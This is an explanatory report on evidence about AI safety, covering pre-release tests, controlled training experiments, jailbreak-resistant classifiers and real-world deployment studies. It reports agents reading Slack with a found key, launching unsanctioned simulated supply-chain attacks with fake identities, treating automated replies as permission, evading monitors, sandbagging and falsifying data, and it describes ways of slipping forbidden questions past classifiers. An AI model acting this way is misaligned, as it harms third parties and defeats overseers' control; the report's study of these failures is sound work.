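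Other tests gave the agent a specific opportunity to misbehave. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, ran one in which a model could falsify data in a simulated research project. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Behaviour | Who measured it | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 5 | 0 |
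| Looked for another way past a warning or access error | OpenAI | 64 | 19 |
| Attacked a planted target outside a hacking exercise | OpenAI | 55.4 | 0 |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | OpenAI | 52 | 0 |
| Falsified data labels | Apollo Research | 36 | 0.17 |
| Completed an attack on software outside a hacking exercise | AISI | 6.3 | 29.2 |

A model that shows no misconduct in a test may still misbehave later. An agent with a 0.6 per cent chance of misconduct in each run would get through 500 runs without any about 5 per cent of the time. OpenAI makes a similar point about its planted targets, which were two services in unusually hard exercises and so provide little evidence about other work.

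OpenAI also tried to estimate how Astra would behave in ordinary use. It took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Sol and Astra each continue the work from the same point, while another model simulated the tools. A monitoring program flagged serious misconduct 73 times for Sol (about 1 in 740 tasks) and 34 times for Astra (about 1 in 1,600). Both rates are low, and the difference between them is too large to be due to chance.

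Not every category improved. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

### A simulation in which the newer model did worse

AISI's test ranks Sol and Astra in the opposite order. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people build into their own products. AISI had switched off the filters that should block such activity.

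The models were asked to solve a difficult hacking exercise. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models imitated the internet, so the agents could not reach anything real. Although nobody had asked them to attack outside software, Astra submitted malicious code to simulated open-source projects, invented identities to deceive the developers, and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

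Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, because a count of completed attacks would miss those that a weaker model attempted but failed to complete. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities in general more often than the older models, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

OpenAI's planted-target test also offered a forbidden shortcut in a hard hacking exercise, but Astra never took it. OpenAI designed the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It did not train Astra on copies of the test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. Astra may have learned to leave the surrounding test equipment alone without learning to do the same with strangers' software on the internet. The two results suggest that good conduct in one setting is weak evidence of good conduct in another, even when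 the settings look alike.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In an AISI count that OpenAI published in the system card, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they more clearly ruled it out. The 12 per cent is well below the 29.2 per cent that AISI reported later in September, so the rate probably depends on details of the set-up or the counting. The later figures are still useful for ranking the three models.

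Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The automatic reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A human supervisor could have stopped the attack by refusing permission, but a company that leaves Astra to work overnight with nobody to answer would not have that protection.

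### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Testers look for signs of this awareness in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. Astra's mentioned a possible test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. In Apollo's tests, it did so in 41.1 per cent of runs at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 per cent at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence either way, given this awareness and the short testing time.

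Some of the improvement is too large to explain easily by Astra recognising that it was being tested. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If it recognised the test in half of them and behaved well only for that reason, its rate in the other half would be about 0.34 per cent, still roughly a hundredth of Sol's 36 per cent. To explain the whole fall, Astra would have to recognise nearly every run as a test and, in many of them, not mention this in its reasoning. When OpenAI removed the Codex tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

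Unspoken recognition is harder to rule out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the system card, acknowledges that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to underperform, it did so undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage.

This also weakens the result from the Codex tasks, because the monitor judged misconduct partly by reading the chain of thought. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could be misconduct that the monitor missed. OpenAI replies that it saw evasion mostly when it had instructed the model to evade, and that a monitor can spot many highly destructive actions without the chain of thought. That reply is more convincing for actions like deleting a database than for deliberately poor work, which looks much like an honest mistake.

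Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse. An agent that thinks the internet around it is fake may see no harm in attacking it, and Astra often considered whether the internet in AISI's simulation was fake. If it attacked only when it correctly judged that its targets were unreal, the 29.2 per cent figure would overstate the danger. But models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before they acted out of bounds. During one of AISI's own cyber exercises, agents acted against real people and organisations. A model that mistakes a real environment for a simulated one could do serious harm even if it would never knowingly attack anyone.

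### Whether a safety score measures more than capability

A safety test can also mislead by measuring general ability instead of safety. For example, a model that knows more will do better on an honesty test that asks about common misconceptions, even if nobody has worked on its honesty. A developer could then present a gain in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and others call safetywashing.

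In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and others compared dozens of chat models on many safety tests. They measured how closely the scores on each test followed the models' general capability and the computing power used to train them. Many of the tests had high correlations, which means they can't separate work on safety from the effects of building a stronger model. Ren and others want researchers to look instead for improvements that raise safety more than they raise other abilities.

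An improvement can be valuable even when the correlation is high. A patient who gets fewer false answers benefits whether the cause was a larger model or a special project. The cause matters more to a funder, who wants to know whether safety research is needed to get the improvement. The correlation doesn't answer this conclusively, because newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training, and either could have raised the score. A low correlation doesn't make a test good either, as Ren and others point out. A test that assigned scores at random would also have a low correlation.

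AISI made a similar comparison with attack data from a public contest. It plotted models' resistance to attack against their scores on GPQA, a standard set of hard science questions, and found that a linear fit explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). More capable models were not reliably harder to misuse, which fits AISI's view that protection depends mainly on the work a company puts into it. However, the comparison covers models from 2025 or earlier, and large differences in companies' efforts could have hidden a modest effect of capability.

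Capability alone is also a poor explanation for Astra's better conduct. Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5 but exceeded its authority more often, and in AISI's simulation the attacks became more frequent with each new model. The way OpenAI built Astra probably made it more careful in the company's own tests. But OpenAI changed the pre-training data, the grading of answers during training and the training against attacks, so comparing Sol with Astra can't show which of these changes helped.

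## Controlled experiments on what targeted research adds

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a single change, which the comparison of Sol with Astra could not. Most of these experiments use small models that anyone can download, so the effects in commercial systems may be larger or smaller.

### Training a model to report how sure it is

Many developers teach models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess costs nothing, as in ordinary test grading. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence, q, with each answer and changed the reward to

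reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term penalises the distance between the model's confidence and the result. Suppose an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the model claims to be certain, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it reports 60 per cent, the expected reward is 0.36, the most it can earn with that answer. A calibrated model's expected reward is the square of its chance of being right, so it still gains by finding better answers.

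The researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. One copy was trained with the ordinary reward and another with the new reward.

| Measure | Ordinary reward | Confidence reward |
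|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar questions | 63.0 per cent | 62.1 per cent |
| Calibration error on similar questions | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination on similar questions | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on six other tests | 53.9 per cent | 56.2 per cent |
| Calibration error on six other tests | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Discrimination on six other tests | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the agents that the Princeton team tested were weak at it. In the controlled trial, discrimination under the ordinary reward was 0.50, no better than guessing. Agents may therefore be poor at spotting their own failures partly because developers have not rewarded them for it, although the trial tested single answers and not long tasks with tools.

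A fairer comparison for the new reward is a second model that rates the first one's answers. On the six other tests, the best-calibrated such model had a calibration error of 0.24, close to the new method's 0.21, but its discrimination was only 0.58. This approach also required training and running two large models instead of one. In mathematics, a version of the new method that was first trained on written examples of uncertainty had the best calibration, but it lost considerable accuracy on other subjects.

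The formula also has to be right. If a logarithmic penalty, which forecasters also use, replaces the squared one, the model with a 60 per cent chance of success would score about −0.07 on average for reporting its confidence honestly. It could get a higher score, 0, by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking" and shows experimentally that it can happen on practical datasets.

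### Training a model to abstain at a chosen level of risk

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating in each question how confident a model must be before it answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a training method. They put a random confidence threshold in each prompt and set the penalty for errors to match, so a wrong answer lost 1 point at a threshold of 50 per cent and 9 points at 90 per cent. The method failed because the model abstained about as often whatever the threshold, and declined too many questions even when errors carried no penalty.

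Wu and colleagues blamed the difficulty of learning from so many thresholds at once. They had more success when the model output a confidence estimate with each answer and a separate rule discarded answers whose confidence was below the threshold. With this method, a small model trained on mathematics was about as well calibrated on obscure factual questions as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it answered far fewer of them correctly.

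*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the failure and traced it to a step in the training algorithm. The algorithm collects several attempts at a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose half of the attempts are wrong and half are abstentions. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the rewards are −1 and 0, so each attempt is 0.5 points from the average. At 90 per cent, the rewards are −9 and 0, so each is 4.5 points away. Dividing by the spread turns both distances into 1, so the larger penalty has no effect on what the model learns.

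Groups that contain all three outcomes (right, wrong and abstained) preserve some of the difference, but they were rare. He and colleagues removed the division. Very large penalties could then dominate training, so the researchers gradually scaled down all rewards at high thresholds, which leaves the best decision for each question unchanged. When they put the division back, the threshold again had no effect on the model's behavior, which is good evidence that the division was the cause.

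Raising the requested accuracy from 10 to 90 per cent increased the repaired 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from 19 to 49 per cent of questions, on average across eight tests. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68 to 81 per cent, still short of the 90 per cent requested. These averages imply roughly 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 14 fewer correct ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. *CalibraRL* (2026) tries to improve the trade-off by basing the reward for abstaining on how often the model's other attempts at the same question succeed.

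The gains were smallest on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, which tests such facts, the model missed the requested accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 after ordinary training. It gave fewer wrong answers because it abstained more, but the answers it did give were hardly more reliable. He et al. attribute such errors to missing knowledge, which this training can do little to correct.

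Their study also independently retested the MIT method on two newer Qwen models and confirmed its main benefit. They used a score that adds points for correct answers and deducts them for wrong ones, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 90 per cent. The method raised this score from 0.167 to 0.235 in the smaller model and from 0.195 to 0.236 in the larger, and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, it did not help the larger model on SimpleQA-Verified.

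### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Researchers can also test what a filter adds without changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A list of rules, called the constitution, sets out what is allowed, such as explaining school chemistry, and what is not, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for each rule, and the researchers add translated, reworded and disguised versions. They use these examples to train one classifier that reads the user's request and another that reads the answer as it is generated and can stop it partway through. If the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

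Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a protected prototype model, with rewards of up to $15,000 for finding a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but nobody got all ten answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did.

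An improved version refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7 per cent. The human attackers had tested the prototype, not this version, so the study did not show that one system could withstand skilled attackers while rarely refusing harmless requests.

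Attackers later got past the design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could scatter a forbidden question through computer code and have the model reassemble it. They could also make the model write in code words, such as calling dangerous chemicals food flavourings, so that the answer looked innocent by itself. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request.

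That took half as much computation again to run, so the team looked for ways to reduce it. The final system applies a simple formula, called a linear probe, to signals that the model already computes while it writes, which adds almost no computation. The probe flags 5.5 per cent of exchanges as suspicious, and only those go on to a full classifier. In the table, a high-risk attack is one that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

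| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Requests refused in ordinary use | High-risk attacks found | Attackers' queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.073 per cent | 13 | 695,000 |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 0.038 per cent | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cheap classifier first, full one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036 per cent | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe first, full classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050 per cent | 1 | 198,000 |

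The clearest gain is the reduction in compute. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 study, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent of requests. Compared with that version, refusals fell by about a third. Refusals are rare, at 1 request in 2,000, and some of the refused requests will have been harmful.

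The evidence of stronger protection rests on a small number of attacks. If the final system were no better than the older design, about 3.7 high-risk attacks would be expected in 198,000 queries, and one or none would occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, which is better evidence that reading the request and answer together helps. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

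Two attacks that evaded the classifiers also cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent in one case and 49 per cent in the other, so a successful attacker may get much worse help. Even so, experts outside the reward programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table. A defence that holds in one trial may fail once attackers have had time to adapt.

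### Training against covert actions

Such filters look for dangerous requests and answers, and may miss an agent that hides its own misconduct. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train models not to hide misconduct. Scheming means secretly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. It is hard to observe directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They gave OpenAI's reasoning models written principles against covert action and trained them to reason about these principles before acting.

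The researchers compared the models before and after this training, in situations that differed from the training ones. Covert actions became much rarer but did not disappear, and further red-teaming still uncovered misconduct.

The models often recognised that they were being tested. When the researchers altered a model's written reasoning to make it more or less aware of this, greater awareness led to fewer covert actions. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

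Comparing trained and untrained models can't remove this doubt, because the same training may make a model both more honest and better at noticing tests. To separate the two effects, researchers would need situations that both models take to be real, or records of how each behaves in ordinary use.

### Finding where sycophancy enters

Researchers can more easily design a remedy for a fault if they know which training stage produces it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five families whose developers publish versions from more than one stage. For some families, they could test the base model, the model after training on example answers, the model after training on preferred answers, and the release version. They used multiple-choice questions and measured two kinds of sycophancy separately.

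In the first kind, the user includes a wrong claim with the question. Every base model already moved towards the claim, and moved further when it came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. The team compared ten pairs of these claims in each model family on each of four sets of questions. Post-training changed how much the claims mattered, but in 196 of 200 cases the claim that moved the base model further also moved the released model further.

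In the second kind, the model answers correctly and the user then objects without giving a reason. The base models that could be tested this way mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained version gave up more answers than its base model did. Even on the 20 per cent of questions where they had been most certain, the released models gave up between 6 and 52 per cent of their correct answers.

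Developers commonly try to reduce sycophancy by penalising it while they train a model on people's preferences. For the Tülu 3 family, that would be late, because its models gave in most often after training on example conversations, and preference training then reduced the problem. Its developers would do better to look at those conversations first. In the OLMo 2 family, however, sycophancy grew at every later stage. Penalising sycophancy or changing the example conversations would not necessarily affect how a model treats a wrong claim in the question, because that tendency comes from pre-training.

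The study also shows how a trial could make a model seem less influenced by users when it only favors its original answers more strongly. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts its preference by more than the original answer's lead. On the study's logarithmic scale, a claim worth 2 points overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5. Post-training made the leads 2 to 20 times larger, so the released models changed fewer answers when a claim came with the question, even though the claim shifted their preferences no less. A model like this also keeps its wrong answers when a user tries to correct them.

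Yao and colleagues did not test any remedy, so their results narrow the search for one but don't show what would work. They recorded only the letter the model chose, mostly in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and did not study models that reason before they answer. But in the second kind of test, one released model, Qwen2.5 Instruct, kept most of its firmest answers when the user named an alternative, while other families gave up many or nearly all of theirs. This suggests that a better training recipe is possible.

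### Automated researchers and ten known failures

In the broadest set of trials, AI agents did the research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported that an automated agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to repair in small open models: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is measured) and concealed uncertainty.

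Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score before trying again. Agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed, combined over three to five tests. If a method made no progress on one of the tests, its score was zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

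Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved on the original model in a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, to simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct. The improvement did not carry over when the agents worked towards only one test, so the variety of tests was essential.

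Twenty-eight human researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people submitted an idea once and never saw how it scored, while the agents could learn from each result and change course. The agents' final figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which favours lucky scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved every test and preserved the model's abilities, a problem that a second attempt might have fixed. The agents' lead also depends on which human proposals they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human proposals closed 20 per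 cent on average, but Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20 per cent.

An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the cost of training the models, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher received for eight hours.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference to their scores across 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without. But all of these runs began with a review of the published literature, so the result does not show that the agents could do without human research. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods built on a single published technique. Without the literature review, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the sycophancy gap, compared with 29.4 per cent with it, though this comes from one run of each kind.

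A monitor found cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result. Cheating would be harder to catch on problems without a dependable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on hard-to-check problems could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Every failure in the study already had public tests, so the paper's narrower title describes the evidence better than the title used on Anthropic's research blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

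### What a successful trial says about further research

The trials show that effort can reduce specific failures, but they don't show how much more twice the effort would achieve. To measure that, a funder would have to give similar teams different amounts of time or money and compare their results.

The automated study comes closest to this because it recorded a score after every attempt. But the best score so far can never fall, and some of its rise is luck. Each attempt was also unusually quick. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each experiment would take far longer.

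In one experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap with some 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72 per cent, using a procedure that Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times less efficient. This comparison doesn't establish sharply diminishing returns, or that the last seven points required all the additional work, because Anthropic's full training serves many purposes besides fixing these ten failures, and Sonnet 5 was working directly towards the score used in the comparison.

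Published experiments can make research look more productive than it is. Researchers prefer to study failures they can measure, and methods that work are easier to publish. Small models with little safety training also have more room for improvement than a commercial model whose developer may already use a similar method.

Failed trials can mislead in the other direction. Within a year of Wu and colleagues' negative result, He and colleagues had made the method work with a model of about the same size, largely by removing one division from the training algorithm. Until then, it was reasonable to think that a single model couldn't follow different levels of risk, and other researchers had argued that small models lacked the capacity for it.

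A developer also cannot add up the gains from separate trials. Chen and colleagues warn that repairing one failure can make another worse, so when Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together, they rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them. They did not test whether the repairs would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would usually undergo before its next release.

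## Evidence from systems in everyday use

A fix that works in an experiment may not help customers. Developers can see nearly all everyday use of their models but publish only summaries of it. Researchers, journalists and courts see only parts of it, often those where something went wrong.

### Factual errors and deception in ChatGPT

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it compared the new models with their predecessors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search switched on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model with web access checked the factual claims in each answer. OpenAI reported these results:

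| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (older, fast) | 12.9 per cent | 20.6 per cent | 6.8 |
| GPT-5-main (newer, fast) | 9.6 per cent | 11.6 per cent | 5.9 |
| o3 (older, reasoning) | 12.7 per cent | 22.0 per cent | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-thinking (newer, reasoning) | 4.5 per cent | 4.8 per cent | 7.2 |

The new models also made fewer claims, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. But this can't explain the whole improvement, because incorrect claims fell by more than correct ones. GPT-5-main made 13 per cent fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o and, judging from the reported figures, roughly 38 per cent fewer incorrect ones. For the reasoning models, correct claims fell by 6 per cent and incorrect ones by about 70 per cent.

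Human reviewers agreed with the grader on 75 per cent of claims. OpenAI found that, where they disagreed, the grader tended to catch errors the reviewers had missed. Still, disagreement on a quarter of claims is large compared with error rates of 5 to 13 per cent, so the exact rates are uncertain. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy, because the same grader assessed all four.

OpenAI also looked for deceptive answers, which it defines as those that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions, for example by claiming that the model finished work it hadn't done. A monitoring program checked the chain of thought in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged about 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of those from a near-final version of GPT-5-thinking.

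In a separate check, 81 per cent of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84 per cent of the deceptive responses. If deception is rarer in real traffic, a larger share of the flags there may be false alarms. These would make the improvement look smaller than it is. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest responses from both models, the true rates would be about 4.6 and 1.3 per cent, a fall of 71 per cent instead of 56.

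The system card's best evidence from everyday use is on sycophancy, because OpenAI measured it in A/B tests. These tests give different groups of users different models at the same time, so any change in what people ask affects both groups. Sycophancy was 69 per cent rarer in GPT-5-main's answers than in GPT-4o's for free users, and 75 per cent rarer for paying users.

OpenAI called these results preliminary, and GPT-4o was an easy model to beat, since the company had withdrawn one version of it in 2025 for being too sycophantic. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If it used a similar score in the A/B tests, GPT-5 may partly have learned to get good scores rather than to be less sycophantic.

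Some results got worse. On difficult conversations modelled on real traffic, GPT-5-main produced threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content significantly more often than GPT-4o, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content low in severity.

### Conversations about mental health

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis, and how much an update to GPT-5 had improved the answers they get. The table gives the main figures, in per cent.

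| Measure | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show signs | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Fall in faulty responses in real traffic, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65 | 65 | 80 |
| Fall in undesired responses, as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39 | 52 | 42 |
| Faulty responses in an automated test, August version of GPT-5 | 73 | 23 | 50 |
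| Faulty responses in the same test, updated GPT-5 | 8 | 9 | 3 |

A response counts as faulty here if it doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's written standards, so a faulty response isn't necessarily harmful. All three methods found an improvement, but clinicians found a smaller one than OpenAI estimated for real traffic, even though the clinicians compared the update with an older model. One possible reason is that the clinicians judged deliberately difficult conversations. Another is that OpenAI's own measures follow the standards it used in training, and a model can learn to meet those standards without improving as much in psychiatrists' judgment. The clinicians disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time.

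Mental health crises are so rare in ChatGPT messages that estimates of their frequency depend heavily on the detector. OpenAI estimates that 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a million messages, a detector that caught all 100 of these and wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000 of the others would raise about 1,000 false alarms. A slightly stricter detector could therefore change the estimate more than a new model would. OpenAI warns that its figures may change significantly as its methods develop, and that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones.

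OpenAI's later announcements rely more on tests. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) described new evaluations that simulate long conversations. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presented a public benchmark built with more than 80 mental health experts.

Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 per cent of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 per cent for an earlier model. This is about a 14-fold drop in failures, but only in simulation. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on difficult examples of teenagers' safety risks from real traffic, but warned that the scores don't estimate how often failures occur in typical use.

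### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside OpenAI has the conversations, the detector and the grading instructions needed to recalculate these traffic figures. OpenAI has good reason to keep the conversations private, since people in distress have told ChatGPT things they have told no one else. But as a result, outsiders cannot check whether the sample was representative, how many cases the detector missed, or whether OpenAI chose to publish its most flattering measures.

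Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, found a partial way around this in August 2026. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make simulated users more realistic. Its 157 simulated users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 kinds of behaviour, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

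The results support the companies' claim of progress. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82 per cent of the simulated conversations, and the newest models did so in about 2 to 36 per cent. The newest models almost never encouraged suicide, but they still helped with practical tasks, such as writing a farewell note or a story that seemed to be about the user's own death, despite signs that the user was in danger.

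Axios adds that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same response. For example, a model may recommend a crisis line and then write the suicide note the user asked for. A developer that counted only how often its model recommended help would record an improvement, even if the model produced as much dangerous material as before.

Transluce published its transcripts and judging results, so other researchers can check its scores. It also published a template of the agreements it signed with the companies. It can't measure how often real users encounter these failures, because many of its simulated users were deliberately difficult cases.

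### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

A field trial can measure what a model adds to people's work by giving it to some of them and not to others. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, ran such a trial of AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice, and red for a warning the clinician must read before continuing, but the clinician makes every decision.

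*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, about half of whom had an AI decision-support tool. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about 1 visit in 18 and a treatment error in about 1 in 14.

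Patients' own reports were less conclusive. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The study also had a conflict of interest, because its authors worked for Penda, OpenAI and the county government, and the tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The reviewing doctors saw only the written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so some of the apparent drop in errors may reflect better paperwork rather than better care. Reviews by language models showed a larger benefit than the doctors' reviews did, with 22 per cent fewer treatment errors, so a study that relied only on automated graders would have overstated the gain.

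A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), looked at what happened to the patients. It randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of a doctor, to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was whether treatment failed within 14 days, as judged by experts.

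Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. These raw figures are misleading, because officers with the tool and those without it saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

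The tool again improved the records. Reviewers were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used it. But the researchers found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure. This fits the suspicion that notes improved more than care did. Another explanation is that about 98 per cent of patients had no treatment failure with or without AI, which left little room for improvement and would make even a real benefit hard to detect.

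How clinicians respond to advice also matters, because a more accurate model wouldn't help a patient whose clinician dismisses the warning. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4 per cent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of these cases and ignored it in nearly a quarter.

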